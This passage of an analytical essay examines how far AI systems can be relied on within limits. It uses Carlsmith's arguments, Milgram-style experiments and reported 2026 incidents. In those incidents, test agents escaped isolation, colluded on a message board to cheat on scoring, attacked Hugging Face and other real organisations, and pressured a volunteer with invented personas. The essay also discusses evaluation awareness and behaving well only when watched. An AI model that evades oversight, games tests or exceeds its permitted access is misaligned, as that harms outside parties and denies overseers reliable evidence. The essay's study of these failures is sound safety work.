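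The second part matters most for the value of a record. If a system is not hiding anything, testers can study how its conduct changes from one set of safe situations to another and use that to predict the next change. The firm could compare the model's behaviour on $10 and $1,000 invoices before trusting it with $100,000. Carlsmith also expects testers to have a great deal of data, because they can try a huge variety of prompts at computer speed, isolate whatever sets off a bad response, and repeat the tests each time they change the training. This makes surprises on safe inputs much less likely. Testers must still predict how the system will behave on dangerous inputs, however, and if it is hiding something, more data of the same kind may only make them more confident of the wrong answer.

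### Systems that can tell when they are being tested

A system doesn't need to be very clever to behave differently under test. Carlsmith's 2021 report retells a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After every mutation, his program measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, and so survived to multiply outside it. Ofria then randomised the inputs in the test to disguise it, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed. They did this without understanding anything, because the test removed organisms that multiplied quickly during it and left those that multiplied quickly afterwards.

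Language models can recognise that they are probably being tested, because they have read about AI testing and can reason about whether a request is plausible. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included remarks that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, while a belief that the situation was real increased them.

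Some of the measured improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it mistakes for real use. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, but the rate in real use will be 5% if the model never suspects a test there. Testers can try to correct for this by counting how often the model's output mentions being tested, but a model can presumably recognise a test without mentioning it.

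Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, breaks the assumption that tests and use present the same mix of situations. Choosing better test cases can't fix this, because the cases would still differ from use in being tests. The same would be true of a bookkeeper who could always tell an auditor from a customer, however well the auditor chose the invoices.

In these experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, but that isn't a general rule. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may conclude that its actions can't hurt anybody, and in 2026 several models seem to have acted on something like that belief.

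### Agents that left their test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did so during an internal test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing such work, to measure the most the models could do. It had also tried to isolate the models from the internet.

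Many copies of the models were working separately on their own tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an unpaid investigation by his organisation, Redwood Research, and the evaluation group METR. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of these agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5%.

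OpenAI had done both parts of Carlsmith's task in outline. It had trained its models to behave well over some range of situations and built barriers to keep them within a range, but the models removed the barriers. An invoice filter has to withstand suppliers who may want to get around it, while OpenAI's isolation had to withstand the system it was supposed to contain.

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. During the incident, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. A tester who had watched the models only on tasks they could solve would have seen very little of this.

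The agents knew that they were in a test. Most had already cheated to get their answers, but they believed that a further check would disqualify them. According to Greenblatt, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. In this case, knowing they were being tested gave the agents something to cheat at and did not make them careful, although some refused to take part and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical".

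OpenAI's record before July was also less clean than it looked. Agents had left messages for one another during training as early as 12 May, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of this by the end of the month. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

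After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. That is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, and it shows that testing conditions can make a system look worse than it would be in use, as well as better. However, the rate of attacks can't be worked out from the ratio alone. A fall from 20% to 0.2% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold, but confirming the lower rate solely through trials without an attack would take about 1,500 trials in the first case and 30,000 in the second.

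### Agents that thought the world was a test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything.

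Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. While looking for a hidden piece of information, the models came upon real computers and mistook them for part of the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, which sounds like an excellent record. But most of those runs presumably never brought a model up against a real company's computers. What happened in the few that did is more telling:

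- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that what it was about to do would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Harmful software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
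- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out later that the target was real, and stopped.

This is close to the imaginary invoice defect, because the situation is so rare that ordinary testing hardly ever includes it, and one model failed in it every time. Four runs of a single exercise are too few and too similar to give a rate for Opus 4.7, but they show that the figure of 1 in 23,500 would be useless for predicting what it does when it discovers that its target is real.

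Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following their instructions while holding a false belief about where they were. The distinction is fair by Carlsmith's definitions, since a system can do harm by mistake without having bad objectives. Anthropic's reading fits the internal model best. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model carried on after recognising the truth, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever it believed. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder reading, and was arranging for METR to review the transcripts.

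The latest of the three models behaved best. Newer models might handle such discoveries better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from this result, because the three models met different situations and nobody ran a controlled comparison. All three cases arose from the same false belief, that a real target was fictional. Even if a designer has ensured that a model behaves well towards targets it knows are real, the model may still behave badly towards real targets it thinks are fictional, and a model that has spent much of its existence in tests may be quick to make that mistake.

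### 122 runs with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models, carried out to compare two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it.

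| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's rate of misconduct, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions in public places where later agents found and used them. The clean row for the other five models is even weaker evidence. If those models shared their 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

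AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and describes its evidence as mixed. It has a partial explanation for why they went so far. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within its limits, much as OpenAI's agents had struggled with tasks they had never solved. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

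Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Open internet access had also seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models became more capable. It had based its confidence on how less capable models behaved, and some of them may have behaved well only because they couldn't have carried out such a plan.

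## Does the human comparison justify trusting AI only within limits?

Finding a situation in which an AI system behaves badly doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. Most people would behave badly in some situation too, and employers hire them anyway. This suggests an argument for treating AI systems the same way:

1. Most people would behave badly in some possible situations.
2. It is still reasonable to rely on them in ordinary situations.
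3. AI systems are like people in the respects that make this reasonable.
4. So it can be reasonable to rely on an AI system in ordinary situations, even if it would behave badly in others.

Milgram's results support the first step, even allowing for participants who doubted the shocks, and people accept the second when they hire a babysitter. The third is much harder to defend. Relying on imperfect people is reasonable partly because one person can do only limited damage, others can usually step in, most people aren't looking for a chance to do harm, and they don't all fail at once. An AI system might differ from people in any of these ways.

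### The case for accepting limits

It is ordinary to rely on people only within limits. Bob the contractor, for example, gets paid but has no access to the bank account. Carlsmith says that human society depends heavily on controlling the options and incentives of people whose aims don't match. An employer who would hire only a contractor who would never steal under any circumstances would probably never get the work done.

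Insisting on good conduct everywhere would be demanding for AI systems too, since designers would have to prepare them for events that will never happen. But it may take less work than it first appears. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot doesn't need to share its owner's politics or taste in romantic partners to be safe in every situation. It could shut down or ask for help when it received an input its designers hadn't planned for. It would still have to recognise such inputs, though, and the men who walked past the lawnmower show how easily an important feature of a situation can go unnoticed.

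In his 2025 essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith gives another reason to accept limits. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current training methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange motives, and that a superintelligent system of this kind would take over the world and make it worthless to people. Carlsmith finds the claim about strange motives plausible, but argues that such motives imply only that a system will behave strangely in some situations. Those may not include the dangerous situations it actually meets, and even there its behaviour might be odd without being catastrophic.

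He imagines two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different idea that implies the same conduct throughout training. If caring about honesty keeps the first system safe, caring about schmonesty may keep the second one safe, as long as the two ideas imply the same conduct in the situations that matter. People's ideas of honesty also differ. Bob and Sally might disagree about some far-fetched cases but agree about nearly all everyday ones, and someone who trusts Sally needn't expect Bob to lie.

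How much such differences matter depends on the system's job. If designers let a system remake the world according to its values, it would push those values to extremes, where a small error in them could be disastrous. Carlsmith compares this with creating the most catlike image possible. A system that only has to reject forbidden actions has an easier task, more like picking out the photographs that contain cats.

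This reply exposes a gap in the argument for doom, but it doesn't show that honesty and schmonesty will agree when it matters, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that it does. He thinks strange motives make a system's behavior harder to predict, and that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to turn down power despite such motives.

### Restraint among near equals

Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but Carlsmith remarks that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They would like the money either way, but the cheque takes far less effort. He suggests that people seek power less than they might partly because their abilities are similar to their peers', and because laws, social pressure and their own ethics hold them back. For a system much more capable than the people around it, many more kinds of power might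 be as easy to get as the cheque.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* separates several reasons why a system might hold back. It is mainly about attempts to take over the world, but it can also be applied to smaller offences. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success, *A* the value it places on the result, *I* its objection to what it would have to do to succeed, *F* how much it minds a failed attempt, and *S* the value of its best honest alternative. If the agent weighs these up roughly as a gambler weighs a bet, it will make the attempt when

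*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose a bookkeeper values the money in the safe at 100, her honest job at 10, and getting caught at −200. If she has no scruples (*I* = 0), she will steal once her chance of success is above 70%. Scruples worth 60 raise the threshold to 87.5%. If they are worth 90 or more, she won't steal even when success is certain.

Nobody can measure these quantities in a real bookkeeper, but the formula shows why fear is a weaker safeguard than scruples. As *p* approaches 1, *F* stops affecting the result. A system that holds back only because it might fail therefore becomes less safe as its abilities improve. A system that objects strongly enough to the act itself stays safe, as long as the improvement doesn't weaken its objection.

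Power may weaken scruples too. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had people act as leaders in games played for real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and could increase their own earnings by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second experiment, people who were more honest behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The rules allowed every choice, so some leaders may not have thought they were doing anything corrupt.

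Some AI safety researchers wonder whether virtue depends on a balance of power. A person tempted to lie may stop because she imagines the shame of being found out, even when that is unlikely. A far more capable AI system might know that nobody would find out, and would then lack this reason to stop. But some people keep promises to the dead, who will never complain, because they want to be people who keep their word. This kind of pride could in principle survive a great difference in power. There is little human evidence either way, because even dictators depend on guards and officials who could turn against them.

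Another reply is that AI systems may not want power, because they lack the evolutionary history that gave people their ambition. But power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although nobody had rewarded them for touching these objects. OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this, however, so the result doesn't show that training couldn't prevent it.

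The most practical reply is to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful for their surroundings. A system that is good at one kind of scientific research, but bad at hacking and persuasion, could help cure cancer. People can also use other AI systems to help guard it. Carlsmith discusses both possibilities, but warns that developers will have strong incentives to make their systems more capable, and that safeguards will become obsolete if they can't keep up. The human comparison is therefore most convincing for systems that people could still stop, and each more capable version needs a new assessment.

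### Yielding to pressure and waiting for a chance

Hardly any of Milgram's participants went to the maximum when they could choose the shock themselves, so they were not waiting for an opportunity to hurt someone. A bookkeeper who steals when the audits stop is different, because she already wanted the money and only the auditors held her back.

Limits work better on someone who yields to pressure than on someone waiting for a chance. The person who yields has no reason to seek out the pressure and may even help to avoid it, like Jimmy, who stayed away from McDonald's to keep his promise. The person waiting for a chance has a reason to look for gaps in the limits, and perhaps to make them. In discussions of AI, this is part of the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. If designers stop a system from lying, it may find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as a lie. It may do this without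 hating its designers, because the rules make its goal harder to reach.

Most of the human experiments concern people who yielded to pressure or failed to notice that someone needed help. They support limited reliance on AI systems that fail in those ways, but much less on a system that is waiting for a chance to misbehave unobserved.

A system's good record may not show which kind of system it is. Some writers on AI risk ask people to imagine themselves in the system's place. Suppose slow-witted but very strong captors force a man to do their office work. They hit him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after a few months he does neither. Now the captors plan to make many copies of him, each stronger than they are. They aren't worried about a revolt, because hitting him has always worked. But his good conduct shows only that he has learned what they punish, and he may still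 want to leave as much as ever.

The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect. The man had a life before his capture and wants it back, and his captors can't remove that wish. Training changes the AI system itself, and may remove a bad motive. But it may also teach the system to act on that motive only when nobody is looking, and developers can't yet reliably tell which has happened. The story therefore explains why good behaviour under correction is weak evidence that an AI system won't revolt, though it doesn't show that one will.

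In 2025, Carlsmith found some comfort in the AI misconduct seen so far. Most of it served goals that people could understand, such as being helpful or completing a task, and he knew of no system that had decided to take over in order to create a world that people would find worthless. The attack on Hugging Face the following year fits this pattern, since the agents were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored. But they still worked hard to get round the barriers, so the comfort is limited, because even an ordinary goal can give an agent enough reason to defeat its limits.

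Testers can try to tell the two kinds of failure apart by varying pressure and supervision separately. If a model misbehaves under pressure even though it knows people are watching, it is probably yielding. If it misbehaves without pressure, and only when it seems to be alone, that looks more like waiting for a chance. The second test works only if the model believes it is alone.

### A thousand copies of one bookkeeper

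Suppose a company employs 1,000 bookkeepers, each with a 1% chance of stealing in any year. If they decide independently, about ten will steal each year, and the others can keep the business running. Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI model, all of which will misbehave if a certain event occurs. If the event has a 1% chance of occurring each year and reaches every copy, the average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 copies will fail together in about one year out of 100 and none will fail in the other years.

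Copies also make poor checks on each other. If two people each approve 1 in 100 bad invoices, and their mistakes are independent, they will both approve only 1 in 10,000. Two copies that make the same mistakes will still let through 1 in 100.

These shared failures also change the significance of luck. A person who has never faced a temptation may be more honest than one who gave in to it. But if one office's copy of a model pays a fraudster, another office using the same model has no reason to feel safe just because its copy has never encountered one.

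Copies don't always behave alike, because their instructions and earlier messages may differ. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident refused to take part. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies went wrong on very unusual inputs, people could use the vast majority of the others to help deal with them. This could work if the cause appeared in only a few places, but not if it were a news story that every copy read on the same morning.

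Shared failures do have one advantage. If somebody notices that one copy of a model has failed and reports it, every firm that uses the model can learn about its own copy, and the developer can correct them all. By contrast, an employer whose human bookkeeper steals learns little about the rest of the staff.

### Testing the same agent again and again

Milgram could not usefully test volunteers again once they had learned that the learner was an actor, but researchers can start every run of a language model with no memory of the last. The trading experiment based on the collapse of FTX ran each model nearly 55,000 times, far more than a psychologist could test one person.

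Testers can also look for situations that separate motives which usually lead to the same conduct. In Carlsmith's example, natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly wanted sex, status and safety. He thinks a determined tester could have discovered this long ago, starting by offering early humans contraception, as long as people weren't hiding their motives.

The comparison favours AI systems when it comes to testing, since a firm can know more about how its model handles invoices than it will ever know about a new clerk. But an employer also knows a good deal about clerks without testing them, because he is human too. He can guess that a clerk will be careless when tired or reluctant to report a friend. He has much less idea what will make a language model behave badly. Few people would have guessed that deleting a model's earlier comments could make it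 more likely to give shocks. Thousands of tests can make up for some of this ignorance, at least where they are safe to run and the model doesn't recognise them.

### Red flags and the omnipotence test

Carlsmith calls it "a red flag about your project" if a system's objectives would lead it to harm people in some physically possible circumstances. Almost every human would also do something terrible in some such circumstances, so the warning can seem too strict. But an employer learns little from discovering this about a babysitter, because he already knows roughly how extreme the circumstances would have to be. Designers who discover it about an AI system learn that they didn't give it the objectives they intended. They may not know how close the dangerous circumstances are to ordinary use, so they have reason to find out before relying on limits.

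Yudkowsky has proposed a stricter standard, the omnipotence test, which Carlsmith quotes. It requires an advanced AI system to stay safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If designers predict that it might then act destructively, they should treat this as a bug. No human would pass this test, so an employer could not use it to hire people. Glaucon thought that even the ring of Gyges, which only made its owner invisible, would corrupt anyone.

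Carlsmith doubts that the test always has an answer. He doesn't think there is a single fact about what an omnipotent version of himself would do, let alone an "omnipotent version of my mom's dog". The answer depends on how the dog became omnipotent and what that did to its mind. He would rather ask how a system would behave after a particular process of improvement, such as further training. Developers can at least investigate that question, and they face it whenever they release a new version.

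The test is more useful for checking safeguards than for choosing whom to rely on. It draws attention to good behaviour that depends on a system's weakness and so could disappear when the system improves. Carlsmith also mentions another of Yudkowsky's ideas, that designers should build systems that never search for ways to kill people, rather than systems that search and find none. Similarly, an employer would dismiss a bookkeeper if he knew she tried the door of the safe every evening, even if it was always locked and no money was missing.

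Even systems that never search may have different reasons for not searching. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes someone who goes to get a coffee and never considers taking over the world to make sure he gets it. He would reject the idea at once if it came up. A sociopath might never have thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would be delighted by the suggestion. Both have behaved well so far, but a chance remark could lead the sociopath to rob his neighbour.

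### When obedience is the aim

Milgram treated his participants' obedience as disturbing, but developers usually want AI systems to follow instructions. Someone who knew only that 26 of the 40 men had done what the experimenter wanted might therefore see their obedience as a good quality in an assistant.

The obedient participants would probably have been poor assistants even by that standard, since the session recordings show that they often broke the procedure. They may have served the experimenter's apparent wish for more shocks rather than his stated wish for a memory test, so Robbins asks what an obedient agent is aligned to.

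The same question arises when a person uses an AI system for a long time. She may start by giving careful instructions and checking every answer, and end up tired and willing to accept anything. Robbins worries that current systems give the tired user what she seems to want and never remind her of what she asked for earlier. This is an analogy, not an experimental result, and Robbins goes too far in suggesting that AI systems never push back, since Kimi-K2.5 refused in every trial to finish the shock experiment. But the analogy does show that a promise that the system follows instructions is incomplete unless it specifies whose instructions count and which take priority when they conflict.

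Milgram's experiments also suggest that designers should treat orders to continue differently from orders to stop. In one version, participants stopped when the experimenter told them to, even though the learner urged them to go on. In the other versions, participants who refused to give the next shock left everyone else free to act. A well-designed AI system could likewise refuse to do something harmful without resisting people who want to correct it or switch it off.

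A system that is uncertain can't always stop safely, for example if it controls a patient's breathing. Making a few rules absolute doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith thinks that a system with an absolute rule against lying might put avoiding any chance of a lie above everything else, and so be of little use. If the rule has too little weight, other goals will override it. He favours giving such rules great but limited weight, which means accepting that the system may sometimes break them.

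### What a limited claim must state

A driving licence certifies a driver only within limits. It may cover just cars with automatic gearboxes, or require her to wear glasses, and nobody takes it as a judgement of how she would drive a racing car.

Carlsmith's division of the work, into securing good behaviour on some set of inputs and keeping the system within that set, implies that a claim about an AI system should name the set and the people who enforce it. The risk of rare failures and the speed at which systems change add two more requirements. A useful claim should therefore state:

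- the situations it covers
- the failure rate it tolerates
- who keeps the system within those situations
- what voids the claim

The situations include what the system can do as well as what it receives. "Processes invoices" is too vague, but a firm can check "pays invoices in English from approved suppliers, up to $1,000 each, with no access to other accounts". The description should also cover features that might affect the model's conduct, such as session length and whether the model can see its earlier comments. Nobody can list every such feature, so the claim should specify which ones the testers varied.

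The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose the firm pays 100,000 invoices a year and accepts one unauthorised payment in 10,000. It should expect up to about ten a year, costing at most $10,000. Supporting this rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, on the same mix of invoices. The firm also needs a cap on the total it could lose to a fraudster before someone steps in. If a single failure could be catastrophic, no sample of this kind could justify the claim.

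The enforcers must be people who have the time to notice a problem and the authority to stop the system. Naming the firm isn't enough, as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack show. The enforcers can use software, including other AI systems, but another copy of the same model may share the fault it is supposed to catch. They also shouldn't rely on the model to report that it has left its limits.

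Several kinds of change should void the claim, at least until someone tests the system again:

- a new version of the model, or new tools for the old one
- a higher payment limit or a new kind of supplier
- the removal of a human check
- a serious failure by any copy, in any firm
- evidence that the model behaves better when it thinks people are watching

The last of these is the most serious, because it casts doubt on the tests as well as on the model. A firm whose model makes mistakes on invoices in Portuguese can exclude those invoices and keep the rest of its claim about the model. But if the model behaves well only when it is being observed, the firm can no longer tell which parts of the model's record to believe.

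The firm must also be able to do without the model when the claim lapses. If it has dismissed every clerk who knew how to pay an invoice, it will be under pressure to decide that the new version is close enough to the old one.
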